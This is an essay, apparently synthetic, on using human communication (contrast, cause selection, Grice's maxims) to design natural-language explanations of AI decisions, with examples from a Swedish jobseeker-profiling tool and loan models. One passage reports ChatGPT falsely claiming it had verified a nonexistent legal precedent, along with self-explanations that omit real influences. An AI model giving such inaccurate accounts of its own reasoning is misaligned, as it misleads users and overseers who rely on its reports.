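# Human communication as a basis for natural-language explanations of AI decisions

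## What an explanation of an AI decision is, and what human communication could add

The field of explainable artificial intelligence aims to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. Some of its methods produce charts and scores, and others produce sentences. An obvious guide for designing the sentences is how people explain their judgements to one another. They answer a question, pick out a few reasons, leave out what the listener already knows and stand by what they have said. It is less obvious how much of this applies to a system that predicts who will repay a loan or find a job.

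### A list of ten factors

In March 2020 Arbetsförmedlingen, the Swedish public employment service, began using a statistical tool in 32 municipalities to help decide which jobseekers should get a place in Prepare and Match, a programme in which independent providers coach people towards work. *Trustworthy AI in the public sector* (Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson, 2024) describes the version that ran until April 2023. The agency had trained a neural network on 1.1 million records from a ten-year period to estimate the probability that a person would find work within six months. A second step used this estimate, the number of days the person had been out of work and thresholds fixed by the agency to sort the person into one of three groups: too near the job market to need the programme, suitable for it, or too far away. Caseworkers saw the recommendation beside a ranked list of ten factors.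 Jobseekers got a letter with the top four, such as unemployment duration, unemployment history, city of residence and working time. Neither list showed whether a factor had counted for or against the person, or how much.

The list did not help caseworkers much. For *Krom*, an evaluation of the programme's first year, Bennmarker, Lundin and colleagues (2021) interviewed 14 caseworkers, and 13 said that the tool's result sometimes clashed with their own view of a client. One said of refusals that "sometimes one cannot really understand what tilts the scale". A strategist at the agency told Berman and colleagues in 2021 that the tool was a "black box" and that "you do not really know why it has come up ...".

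This would matter less if caseworkers could simply overrule the tool, but they have had to argue against its recommendations, which is hard without knowing what those recommendations rest on. Arbetsförmedlingen's *How we assess how quickly you can get a job*, a web page for the public, describes an officer who considers the tool's proposal along with the agency's other data and then decides. In the programme's first year, though, a caseworker who wanted a place for someone the tool had turned down had to persuade a special working group. Some of the caseworkers Bennmarker and colleagues interviewed had tried, and none had succeeded.

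### Explaining a judgement

An explanation consists of an explanandum, which is what somebody wants explained, and an explanans, which is what somebody offers to explain it. In Hempel and Oppenheim's 1948 model, developed mainly with the natural sciences in mind, one explains an event by citing particular circumstances and a general law. In *What do you base that conclusion on?*, a thesis on how AI systems might explain themselves in dialogue, Berman (2026) illustrates this with a toddler who falls over. The toddler falls because their centre of mass has moved outside the base of support (circumstance) and bodies without adequate support accelerate towards the ground (law).

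The explanandum there is an event in the world. When an AI system predicts or recommends something, the explanandum is a judgement. The two are easy to confuse because people ask about both with "why". In another of Berman's examples, Emma asks Noah why he thinks it will rain. "My phone says so" is a good answer, even though the phone doesn't cause rain. Similarly, asking why a bank's model predicted that an applicant would default is a question about the model, not about why borrowers default. The true answer is whatever the model used, even if it has no bearing on whether she will default.

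An explainer also has to settle which judgement to explain. The Swedish letters presented the factors behind a person's estimated chance of finding a job as reasons for the decision. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* (Berman, 2024), a linguistic study of the letters, describes a 50-year-old who has been out of work for two weeks and has an estimated 40 per cent chance of finding a job. The tool classes this person as too near the job market. If age lowered the estimate considerably, the letter will list it among the factors that contributed to the assessment, and the reader will conclude that being 50 helped to put them near the job market, when it actually counted against that classification.

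### Explanation and argument

Following Bex and Walton, Berman distinguishes an explanation, which helps the listener understand something (in this case, what the speaker's judgement rests on), from an argument, which aims to convince the listener of a claim that is still open. One sentence can do both. When a doctor says she recommends surgery because studies favour it, she may be reporting how she reached her view or defending it, and if she did reach it that way, the listener doesn't need to know which.

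In an example from Berman, Oliver applies for sickness benefit and the social insurance agency refuses him. The agency's stated ground is that, although he cannot do his present work, he can look for other jobs that his condition allows. The actual reason is that the caseworker suspects him of faking his symptoms, because Oliver lives in a neighbourhood with repeated reports of welfare fraud. The stated ground may be a sound argument for refusal, and it might hold up on appeal, but it does not explain the refusal because it played no part in the decision. If Oliver mistakes it for the explanation, he could spend months gathering medical evidence about other jobs without being able to challenge the suspicion that led to the refusal.

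Arguments can still be useful. As Berman grants, a language learner who asks an AI tutor why one idiom is better than another may get more from a convincing argument than from an account of how the tutor arrived at its preference. But when the decision concerns benefits, a loan or surgery, the person needs an explanation of how the system reached it, and an argument given instead can do harm because it is convincing.

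### Who puts the reasons into words

There are two ways to produce these explanations. In the older one, a model makes the prediction, and an interface designed by people turns information from the model into sentences. MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that recommended antibiotics, worked from hand-written rules and could show which ones it had applied. For the Swedish letters, professionals at the agency wrote a template with slots, and the neural network had no part in the wording.

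In the newer arrangement, a large language model produces the answer and, on request, a self-explanation, which is its own account in words of why it gave that answer. The model is trained mainly to predict the next piece of a text, and this training enables it to answer almost any follow-up question fluently. Berman recalls a case from 2023 in which such an answer was false. Two American lawyers had used ChatGPT to find precedents for a suit against an airline, and they asked it whether one of the cases was real. ChatGPT answered that it had double-checked and that the case was in the legal databases, but the case did not exist. Later experiments have also found self-explanations that omit what influenced the answer.

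### Some terms, with a loan

A bank might score loan applicants with a simple formula. Everyone starts with 50 points. The bank adds 2 points for each year in the current job, subtracts half a point for each per cent of income that goes to debt payments, and lends to anyone whose final score is at least 50. An applicant with three years in her job who spends 40 per cent of her income on debt payments scores 50 + 6 − 20 = 36, so the bank refuses her.

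The formula is an interpretable model because people can follow each step from the inputs to the output. The Danish employment service has used such a model, a decision tree with only five variables. If a jobseeker is not confident of finding work, the tree predicts an 83 per cent risk of unemployment, whatever else is true of that person.

An opaque model is one whose steps people cannot follow, usually because there are too many of them and they interact. Berman gives the example of a credit decision made by a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote on a prediction. Of its 100 trees, 88 predicted that the applicant would not pay. The model is not secret, and one could print all its reasoning, but Berman shows that the first tree alone takes thirteen conditions, and there are 99 more trees. Opaque models are also not always more accurate. The Swedish agency measured 68 per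 cent accuracy for its network. Berman and colleagues report that two simpler models the agency had tried reached 66 and 74 per cent, but these predicted how long unemployment would last, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. The refused applicant's scores are +6 for her years in the job and −20 for her debts, relative to someone with neither. If the model is opaque, one has to estimate these scores. LIME, the method behind most of the Swedish list, fits a much simpler model to the opaque model's behaviour on similar cases and takes the scores from it. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* points out that LIME can give different scores for the same prediction.

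A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the outcome. If the applicant had spent 12 per cent of her income on debt, she would have scored 50 and got the loan. Seven more years in her job would have had the same effect. Somebody therefore has to choose which change to mention, and the choice depends on what she could realistically do. Researchers have shown how to produce such explanations for neural networks as well.

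Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the system actually reached its output, and plausibility is the degree to which it sounds right to people. "Your debts are too high" is both faithful and plausible. "Your savings are too small" is plausible but unfaithful, since savings do not enter the formula. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. One of the thirteen conditions on which Berman's first tree predicted default was that the applicant owned their home, which most people would expect to count in an applicant's favour.

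### Three senses of "basis"

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the field should build on what philosophers and psychologists know about how people explain things. He complained that most of its researchers relied on their own intuition of what makes a good explanation. He drew four findings from a survey of more than 250 publications. People ask why one thing happened rather than another. They pick one or two causes out of very many. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. And they fit an explanation to what they believe the listener believes. These findings give engineers good reason to read psychology, but leave open how to use it, because human communication can be a basis for AI explanations in three senses.

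Human communication can supply a form for AI explanations to imitate. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* quotes a good example, a sample letter from the Swedish Social Insurance Agency that reduces a person's benefit from a half to a quarter. To keep the half benefit, the person's capacity for work must be reduced by at least half. This person had worked 24 hours a week for more than three months, which is more than half time, so the benefit is reduced. The recipient can dispute the hours or what they show about capacity, and can work out that working 20 hours a week would not have reduced the benefit.

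Human communication can also supply a norm for judging explanations. People expect one another to claim only what they have evidence for, one of the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, and they expect this even of speakers who regularly fall short. Lastly, human communication can supply a prediction of how people will interpret an explanation. Miller cites de Graaf and Malle's argument that because people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour.

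A designer can have one of these without the others. The employment service's letter had the form. It used the phrase "our assessment", carried a caseworker's signature, and introduced the factors with "in your case". But the agency had programmed the list to start with unemployment duration in every case. We would not think well of a person who wrote "in your case" above the same leading reason in every letter, so the phrase does not meet the human norm.

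People also give explanations that don't reflect their real reasons, and a system that imitates them closely will do the same. Berman describes a doctor who judges by intuition that surgery is right for a patient but cites studies instead, because a strong feeling might seem unprofessional. A system built to copy such consultations would also cite studies. The norm that explanations should give the real reasons favours the more embarrassing answer, which is that the doctor cannot say exactly why surgery seems right.

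Predictions of what listeners will infer are useful to both honest and dishonest designers. They also apply when nobody has tried to imitate conversation, since a reader of a bare list will still wonder why these items are on it. Miller's findings seem most secure when read as predictions of this kind. He himself stresses that cognitive biases influence which causes people select. That is a reason to expect short answers to satisfy people, but it does not show that short answers inform them.

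### Two tests

Before borrowing a feature of human explanation, a designer should therefore ask whether the system has the information that the feature requires, and whether the feature would give listeners a more accurate picture of how the system made the decision.

A system can convey all the information about a decision without helping the listener understand it. The full printout of the random forest is entirely faithful, but few applicants would learn anything from it. A listener can also learn something false from accurate words. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* considers a 45-year-old who has been out of work for a year and whom the tool finds suitable for the programme, which means moderately close to the job market. Assume that age and unemployment duration really were important. A reader still can't tell from the letter whether both factors pointed to a moderate distance, or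 whether one moved the person nearer and the other further away, so that they cancelled out. A reader who guesses wrong will feel that they have understood, and is arguably worse off than one who is merely baffled. Researchers can catch such cases by measuring simulatability, which means asking people who have read an explanation to predict what the system would do with other inputs.

The network weighed 26 kinds of personal data, along with figures for the person's postal area, in ways that probably nobody could state, and most of the factors printed in the letters rested on LIME's estimate of what the network did. The second step was simple. It applied thresholds to two quantities, the estimated chance and the days out of work, each of which always pushed the result in the same direction. The agency had set the thresholds itself, partly to keep enrolment within its budget, and knew exactly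 how this step worked, but the letters left the thresholds out.

*Too Far Away from the Job Market* proposes an improved letter that tells the jobseeker that a statistical tool has estimated their need for support, and that this estimate and the agency's current enrolment criteria together put them in one of three categories. The letter does not list factors, but a jobseeker who received it could at least ask what the criteria were.

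## Contrast and selection: which question is answered and which causes are named

A jobseeker whom the Swedish employment tool judged too far from the job market might ask why it had not found her suitable for the programme. If she thought she was close to finding work, she might instead ask why it had not judged her too close to the job market. Her letter would have listed the same four factors in either case.

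### Fact and foil

When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered, "because that's where the money is". Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, use the story to show how a true answer can fail to address the question. Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone.

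Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, people who study explanation call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. In Bas van Fraassen's example "Why did Adam eat the apple?", which Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard discuss in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), the foil depends on which word is stressed. The question is why Adam, rather than somebody else, ate the apple if the stress is on "Adam", and why he ate that rather than some other food if it is on "apple".

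David Lewis held that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. Lipton built on this to explain how to answer contrastive questions. Under his Difference Condition, which Miller adopts, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q not happening. If a lecturer could have visited either of two universities and only one invited her, the invitation explains why she went there rather than to the other. Her fondness for travel doesn't explain the choice, because it was an equally good reason to visit either.

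A contrastive question is often easier to answer than a plain one. Miller imagines a program that classifies pictures of arthropods. An explanation of why it labelled a picture a beetle rather than a spider need only mention the six legs, whereas a full explanation would also cover the eyes, wings and stinger. If the contrast is with a fly, the explanation has to mention the number of eyes instead, because flies also have six legs.

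The foil can also be something that happened in another case. Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes questions about an alternative outcome from questions that compare two cases, such as "why did you refuse me when you gave my colleague a loan?" Hilton (1991) gives the example of asking why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan in 1945 rather than on North Korea in 1951. One answer is that in 1945 the United States did not have to fear nuclear retaliation from Japan's allies. That would be a poor answer for someone who wondered why the United States used the bomb rather than invading Japan.

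Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller also discusses, argue that some why-questions have no foil. They say these questions are about a plain fact, and that answering them means following an unbroken chain of causes. They think people ask such questions mostly out of curiosity, but an auditor who wants to know how a bank's model arrived at a decision could be asking one for professional reasons.

### The causes people name

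Even after a contrast has narrowed the question, there are usually more causes than anyone would list. In an experiment that Miller describes, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had people read about a Mr Jones, who died when a truck hit his car. The teenager driving the truck was under the influence of drugs. In one version, Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home to enjoy the view along the beach. In the other, he took his normal route but left work a little early. The story is a few paragraphs long, yet Hilton's diagram of it has more than 20 events and 30 causes. Participants imagined themselves as a member of Mr Jones's family and completed a sentence beginning "if only". Those who had read about the unusual route were more likely to change the route in their answers, and those who had read about the early departure were more likely to change the departure time. When Kahneman and Tversky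 asked people to take the side of the teenager's family instead, they more often changed something the teenager had done.

The experiment measured what people wish had gone differently, which isn't quite how they would explain the crash. *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution* (Hilton and Slugoski, 1986) proposed a theory of explanation itself and supported it with two experiments. In this theory, people cite abnormal conditions, meaning those that distinguish this case from ordinary ones. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because it had faulty seals and because there was oxygen in the air. We name the seals because every shuttle launches into oxygen, but few have faulty seals.

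Other tendencies compete with this one. *MoCa* (2023), which compares language models with people on causal judgements, reports from earlier research that people cite actions more readily than omissions, and later events more readily than earlier ones. Miller reports that a deliberate act takes priority over a merely unusual event.

Psychologists have also disagreed about why we leave out the oxygen. Cheng and Novick (1991) describe three kinds of answer. The oxygen may be too normal to mention, or the listener may already know about it. In their own model, a factor counts as a cause when it varies with the effect across the set of events the speaker has in mind, and oxygen does not vary across launches. An AI system would need a sense of what is normal to apply the first account and knowledge of the listener to apply the second. The third mainly requires a set of cases to compare, which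 a bank's model can have.

### One refusal, two questions

The loan applicant refused in the previous section, who has heavy debts and three years in her job, scored 36 and needed 50. Suppose the bank also offers half the sum to anyone who scores at least 30 and has been a customer for at least a year. She became a customer four months ago, so she gets nothing.

If she asks why the bank refused her rather than approving the full loan, a good answer is her debts, along with her short time in the job. How long she has been a customer is irrelevant, because the rule for full loans doesn't use it. If she asks why the bank refused her rather than offering her a smaller loan, the answer is that she has been a customer for only four months. Her debts are irrelevant here, because 36 points are enough for the smaller loan. The two answers have no cause in common, even though the model and the facts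 about her are the same.

If her colleague has the same debts and eleven years in the job, he scores 50 + 22 − 20 = 52 and gets the full loan. Time in the job explains the difference between them, even though her debts took more points off her score than anything else.

The earlier counterfactual explanation, that she would have got the loan with debt payments of 12 per cent, answers the first question well. But someone who had the smaller sum in mind would think she had to cut her debts by more than two thirds, when waiting eight months would have been enough. The bank could compute a counterfactual for the smaller loan, but only if it knew she cared about that outcome. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, point out that researchers often conflate counterfactual and contrastive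 explanations. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the inputs that would change the outcome, while a contrastive one explains the difference between two outcomes. The distinction is less clear when a system has only two possible outputs.

### From human habits to a design rule

The argument for copying these habits is that people explain by contrast and name few causes, and listeners understand such explanations best, so AI systems should explain their decisions the same way. Miller comes close to arguing this when he writes that people seem "cognitively wired" for contrastive explanations, so a layperson will find them more intuitive and more valuable. He adds that a user who supplies a foil also reveals which part of the model she does not understand.

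The first premise is well supported as a claim about a tendency. The support is weaker for AI explanations, because they explain judgements and most of the evidence comes from stories about accidents and other events.

The second premise is harder to assess, because "understand best" could mean that listeners prefer such explanations, that they feel they understand, or that they really do. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) tested mainly the first two. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that chooses its actions by working down a tree of goals, options and conditions, so there is little doubt about its reasons. In the paper's main example, an agent picks up its own staff card and goes to the kitchen for coffee. The full explanation of why it took its own card has six parts. The goal was kitchen coffee, the agent had a card, a staff card was available,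 Ann was not in her office (where there is also coffee), the agent ranks its own card above a colleague's, and it ranks kitchen coffee above coffee from a shop. Explaining why it took its own card rather than a colleague's requires only two of these parts, that it had a card and that it ranks its own higher. Winikoff ran the method on 1,000 randomly generated trees and found that once full explanations had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer.

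He then recruited people online and analysed the answers of 104 of them. They read six scenarios, three about a robot that makes pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone, with full explanations, contrastive ones or none. Trust was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones (medians of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone, on a five-point scale), but not significantly higher than with no explanation. At the end, everyone saw both kinds of explanation side by side. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant difference in the remaining two. Participants rated their own understanding higher with contrastive explanations in only one of the six scenarios. In two scenarios, people who had read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had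 read none.

This evidence modestly supports the premise, but it perhaps better supports the view that people dislike long explanations. Winikoff himself suspects that length or complexity lowered participants' trust. An earlier experiment on self-driving cars, which he cites, found no significant difference in understanding between contrastive and ordinary explanations, although people who had read contrastive ones were better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), a small study of people supervising a ship's collision-avoidance system, most participants welcomed contrastive explanations, and one found the system's proposal easier to accept after seeing the alternatives. This is useful only if the proposal is good, since a bad one would be just as easy to accept.

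### Finding the foil

Winikoff's participants preferred the full explanation in the pancake robot scenario, among others. The contrastive explanation gave the robot's reason for flipping the pancake with a spatula rather than tossing it. The filter removed the fact that the pancake was ready, because both methods required that. Winikoff suggests that participants had never considered tossing, so the explanation left out what they wanted to know and answered a question they didn't have.

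He recommends that users state the foil themselves. If they don't, his method generates an explanation for every alternative the agent could have chosen and merges the results, which is safe but loses some of the brevity gained by using a contrast. A system could also read "why P?" as "why P rather than not P?", but Lipton showed that a proper answer to this has to give all the causes of P. For the foil, many technical methods use the alternative that is closest in the model to the actual output. Buçinca and colleagues object that this may not be the alternative the person has in mind.

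Besch and Gerstenberg investigated how people find an unstated foil. They wrote 15 short scenarios and divided 200 participants into four groups. In one scenario, Frank would like the room to be cooler and Sally opens the window. One group read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose which of three alternatives the questioner really meant. The other three groups did not see the question. One judged what might happen next before learning what Sally did, another judged which alternative was closest to what she did, and the third judged, in hindsight, what could have happened instead. The hindsight judgements predicted the first group's choice of foil best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness, which is the criterion in many of the technical methods, and 0.58 for prior expectations.

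The same researchers gave the task to four language models. With three options, guessing would match the most popular human choice in about 5 of the 15 scenarios. Llama-3.1-70B matched it in 12, GPT-5.2 in 10, and two much smaller models in 6 and 5. The link between choice of foil and judgements of what could have happened instead was also weaker in the models than in people. GPT-5.2 was the most recent model tested, and newer ones may do better, but Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that for now chatbot users may have to state their foil. Their participants also had an easier task than a real explainer, who must think of the alternatives before choosing among them.

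Explaining every alternative is easier when a system has few possible outputs. The bank's only alternatives to refusal are a full loan and a smaller one. It could address both foils in one sentence by telling the applicant that a full loan requires 50 points and she has 36, and that a smaller one requires a year as a customer and she has been one for four months. But she may also have a foil that the model doesn't contain. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) notes that a model and its available features limit the alternatives that an explanation can consider. If she wonders why nobody called her in for an interview, an explanation based on the formula can't answer her, and the bank would have to tell her that it does not hold interviews.

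### Using the likely mistake as the foil

Buçinca and colleagues tried predicting the foil from other people's decisions. In their experiment, published in 2025, participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system tells the participant that many people would choose resistance training for her, but it suggests pilates, which does more for flexibility.

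To produce this, the researchers learned two sets of weights for the same scoring formula, one from a kinesiology expert's choices and the other from laypeople's. The system uses the laypeople's weights to predict the most likely wrong answer, which becomes the foil. It then scores both exercises point by point with the expert's weights and subtracts one set of scores from the other. Only the points where the scores differ go into the explanation, which the language model GPT-4 puts into sentences.

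Participants did five tasks alone, then fourteen with help, then five more alone. The researchers analysed 628 people in five groups. After adjusting for how well people had done at the start, those who had seen contrastive explanations with the predicted foil got 47 per cent of the final tasks right, compared with 39 per cent for those whose explanations gave only the points in favour of the suggestion and 32 per cent for those who had had no AI help. The gain over one-sided explanations was statistically significant but amounts to less than half a task out of five. People shown a randomly chosen foil got 41 per cent right, and the difference from the predicted foil was only marginally significant. People who first made their own choice, which the system then used as the foil, got 43 per cent right, so using the real foil was not clearly better than predicting it. Choosing first also left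 people feeling less competent and less free to choose.

Contrast did not help people notice the system's mistakes. The researchers made the system give wrong suggestions in about 29 per cent of the tasks, and people followed these suggestions 58 per cent of the time with either kind of explanation. The researchers think one reason is that the foil in these tasks was an even worse choice than the suggestion.

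The experiment shows that contrast can teach people about exercise, but not that it teaches them how a system decides. When the simulated system was wrong, its suggestion came from the laypeople's weights but its explanation used the expert's, so participants read reasons for a suggestion that those reasons had not produced. How much people learned was also unrelated to how competent they felt, so asking users whether an explanation helped them would be a poor way to find out.

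### What selection leaves out

Systems that name only a few causes need a rule for choosing them. *From Feature Importance to Natural Language Explanations Using LLMs with RAG* (2024) describes a system that words its explanations with a language model. The paper starts from the finding that people cite abnormal causes, and treats a deviant or high importance score as the machine's equivalent. This seems to confuse how unusual a cause is with how much it affected the decision. Debt payments of 40 per cent might be quite ordinary among the bank's applicants and still lower each one's score by 20 points. A person explaining a refusal might well mention that the applicant lives in a lighthouse, which is unusual, but they would be wrong because the formula takes no account of where people live. If a designer has to choose, the explanation should name the causes that affected the model's decision,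 even when the answer is dull.

Even a rule that tracks the model can hide a cause the listener needed. Suppose the bank also took 4 points off for anyone born abroad. An applicant born abroad, with three years in the job and debt payments of 12 per cent, scores 50 + 6 − 6 − 4 = 46 and doesn't get the full loan. The largest deduction is for debts, so an explanation that names only one cause will name his debts. A counterfactual explanation will show that he would have succeeded with debt payments of 4 per cent, or with two more years in the job. Both explanations are true, but someone born in the country with the same debts and the same time in the job would have scored 50 and got the loan. The 4 per cent figure already includes the effect of his birthplace, which he could detect only by comparing his letter with another person's.

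Human habits of selection might do better here. In an experiment by McCloy and Byrne, which Miller summarises, a man's stops on his way home made him late. Participants were more likely to name a stop as a cause if it seemed inappropriate, such as stopping to buy a burger, than if it was to visit his parents. Someone who thinks it wrong to mark people down for being born abroad would probably mention that deduction first, while a ranking by points puts it last. But the formula doesn't show which deductions are wrong, so the bank would have to add a rule that the explanation always mentions certain attributes.

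Another remedy is to tell users about fairness directly. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations derived from formal definitions of fairness on 48 people recruited online. Each participant made mock parole decisions alone, with an AI recommendation, and with both a recommendation and a fairness explanation. The paper concludes that the explanations made decisions fairer, though the sample was small and was not made up of judges. Such explanations go to the person making the decision, so the applicant born abroad would still have to know enough to ask why the bank had refused him rather than someone with the same job and debts who was born in the country.

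## What listeners infer beyond what is said

The applicant born abroad, whose letter from the bank named only his debts, would probably assume that his birthplace had made no difference, although the bank never said so. He would reason that the bank would have had to mention his birthplace if it had counted against him. People draw conclusions of this kind from almost everything they hear, so an explanation can mislead them even when every word of it is true.

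### Grice's maxims

Paul Grice's 1975 essay "Logic and Conversation" describes how such conclusions arise. Grice observed that conversation is mostly a joint effort towards some purpose that the participants accept. His cooperative principle is that they contribute what this purpose requires at each point, and four maxims spell it out. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the exchange needs and no more. The maxim of quality is to say only what one believes to be true and has evidence for. The maxim of relation is to be relevant, and the maxim of manner is to be clear, which includes being brief and orderly and avoiding ambiguity. Grice phrased the maxims as commands but meant them to describe what people ordinarily do and expect of one another.

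Suppose a driver tells a passer-by that he has run out of petrol, and she answers that there is a garage round the corner. He expects it to be open, although she hasn't said that it is. He infers this using the maxim of relation. She knows he needs petrol, and a closed garage would be no help to him. He has no reason to think she wants to waste his time, so he assumes that if she thought the garage was closed, she would have kept quiet about it or added a warning. He concludes that she thinks it is open. Grice called this an implicature, something a listener is entitled to infer from an utterance although the speaker did not say it.

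If she knew that the garage had closed years ago, the driver can fairly complain that she misled him, even though what she said was true. She could have prevented the inference by adding "but it may be shut on Sundays", without contradicting herself. A designer who foresees that readers will draw a false conclusion from an explanation can prevent it in the same way, often with a few words.

The maxims leave a speaker considerable freedom. Berman points out that Noah, who told Emma that his phone forecast rain, could instead have pointed to the dark clouds or said that it often rains at this time of year. He could also have given all three answers, and which is best depends on what he thinks Emma wants to know. The maxim of quality is harder for him to follow if he only has a strong feeling that rain is coming. If he then pointed to the clouds, he would be citing evidence he hadn't used, like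 the doctor who judged by intuition and cited studies.

### Explaining as conversation

Hilton argued in 1990 that Grice's maxims of conversation also apply to explanations. Explaining a cause, unlike finding one, requires a listener, who has usually asked a question that the explanation answers. Listeners therefore expect of an explanation what they expect of other contributions to a conversation.

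A correct cause can make a bad explanation if it leads listeners to infer something false. An engineer who hears that Challenger exploded because there was oxygen in the air will assume that the speaker had a reason to mention the oxygen, and may wonder what was wrong with the air that day.

Hilton's argument applies less obviously to a bank's decision letter than to a conversation, because the reader can't reply and the bank may care more about avoiding complaints than about being understood. But the reader still has to work out what the bank meant, and she has little to go on except the assumptions she brings to other messages.

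### A bank that adds up digits

Berman imagines a bank that secretly adds up the digits of an applicant's annual income in euros and grants the loan if the sum is even. Sam earns €31,000, whose digits add up to 4, so he gets his loan. The bank tells every applicant that it has granted or rejected the application "on the basis of your income". This is always true, since the bank uses nothing else.

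Sam will most likely conclude that he earns enough. The bank gave his income as its reason, and income normally matters to a lender because people who earn more find it easier to repay. If the bank had used his income in some other way, it would have had to tell him, because he could never have guessed. Sam's reasoning is reasonable, but his conclusion is false because the bank doesn't consider whether an income is high or low.

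The bank refuses an applicant who earns €90,000 because the digits of her income add up to 9, which is odd. She will probably think that the bank wants people who earn more. If she gets a rise and applies again with €92,000, the bank will refuse her again, because the digits add up to 11. If she had earned one euro less when she first applied, she would have got the loan, because the digits of 89,999 add up to 44, which is even. Sam would be no better at predicting the bank's decisions. If a colleague who earns €32,000 asked him about her chances, he would tell her not to worry, and the bank would turn her down.

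What the bank says outright respects the maxim of quality, but it gives too little information and could describe many different rules that use income. A better explanation would be only slightly longer: "We lend when the digits of your income add up to an even number, and yours add up to 9." Applicants would be furious, but they would understand the rule behind the decision.

Berman calls the result an illusion of explanatory grounding. Grounding is the process by which people in a conversation establish what they mutually take to be understood. Someone under the illusion believes that she and the explainer have established the reasons for a judgement when they haven't. The name recalls the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overrate their understanding of things like bicycles and crossbows until someone asks them for an explanation. With a crossbow, the complexity of the mechanism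 is partly what fools people. The digit-sum rule is simple enough for a child, but Sam is fooled because the bank's sentence gave him no sign that anything was missing, so he also won't ask the follow-up question that could correct his mistake.

### The whole truth about a random forest

If the bank said too little, it could say more, but a complete explanation can be very long. A random forest of 100 trees made the credit decision described earlier, and Berman writes out the beginning of a complete explanation of it. The first tree voted no because, among other things, the applicant had no checking account, had asked for 8,724 marks or less, wanted more than 16 months to repay and was no older than 32. Explaining that tree takes about 85 words. If the others are similar, the whole explanation would run to about 8,500 words.

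The full account meets the maxim of quality but breaks those of quantity and manner. Berman thinks it also fails on relevance, because all that detail explains little. A bank using a model like this can't follow all four maxims at once. He notes that designers tend to accept some loss of faithfulness and present estimates of which features mattered most.

The printout could also mislead anyone who read it. An applicant who finds the size of her loan among the reasons for refusing her will infer that asking for such a small sum counted against her, but it may not have. A decision tree sorts applicants by one condition after another, and a condition can make default look less likely before later ones outweigh it. The first tree's list also includes both "no known savings" and savings of between 500 and 1,000 marks, which most readers would take for a mistake. A complete list therefore doesn't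 stop people from drawing false conclusions, and mostly gives them more statements to draw them from.

People who can't be both precise and accurate usually give a vaguer answer. When we ask where a friend lives and somebody says "somewhere in the South of France", we infer that they don't know the town. If we are sure they know it, we infer that they would rather not tell us. Either way, we notice that the answer is incomplete. A bank with an opaque model could be equally open about being vague, by telling the applicant that her savings mattered but that it cannot say exactly how. The digit-sum bank's phrase is just as vague, but applicants don't notice because they think they know how income counts.

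### Lenders who thought they had understood

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested how well people understand a model like this from short explanations. Their random forest, which also had 100 trees, used seven features to predict the risk that a borrower would miss a loan instalment. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests. The table showed the predicted risk for each request and coloured each feature red if it raised the risk or blue if it lowered it. The colours came from SHAP, a feature attribution method that divides among the features the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. The average risk was 32 per cent, and for one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered this by 7 percentage points. Participants could also bring up other requests or invent their own.

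Forty people did this on a video call with a moderator and another 107 did it online. They rated their own understanding several times on a seven-point scale. The online group averaged 4.33 after seeing only the predictions and 4.75 after studying the explanations. Participants then wrote down how they thought the model worked and took an eight-question test, which mostly asked them to predict its output for a new borrower. The online group averaged 2.66 correct answers and the moderated group 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After the researchers showed them their results, the online group's average rating fell to 3.64, below the 4.33 they had given before seeing any explanation. About 72 per cent of the online group and 63 per cent of the moderated group ended up rating their understanding lower than they had just after studying the explanations.

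Some participants had assumed, without being told so, that increasing a feature's value would always push the prediction in the same direction, and they called the model "illogical" when it didn't. Their assumption resembles what Sam infers from the bank's sentence. People who learn that a feature counted assume a sensible rule for how it counted. Berman complains that Chromik and colleagues did not follow up on this finding.

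In the experiment, people felt they understood more after the explanations, but what they understood added less than one correct answer in eight. This doesn't show that explanations made anyone's understanding worse. Everyone saw them before the test, so there was no comparison group, and people may also rate their own understanding lower simply because a bad score is discouraging. Berman also cites a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues, in which people thought they understood a system better when they got an explanation, even one that contained no information about how the system worked.

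### What naming one cause suggests about the others

Suzy has to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. Her flatmate remembers that she is good at one and bad at the other, but not which. If Suzy then says she got in because she passed anatomy, most people would guess that anatomy was her weak subject.

The example comes from *Inference From Explanation*, by Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg. It depends on the habit of citing abnormal causes, which the previous section described. People prefer to cite the abnormal cause when both causes were needed, but they tend to cite the normal one when either would have been enough. Kirfel and her colleagues suspected that listeners know this about speakers and can use it to infer facts that an explanation leaves unstated.

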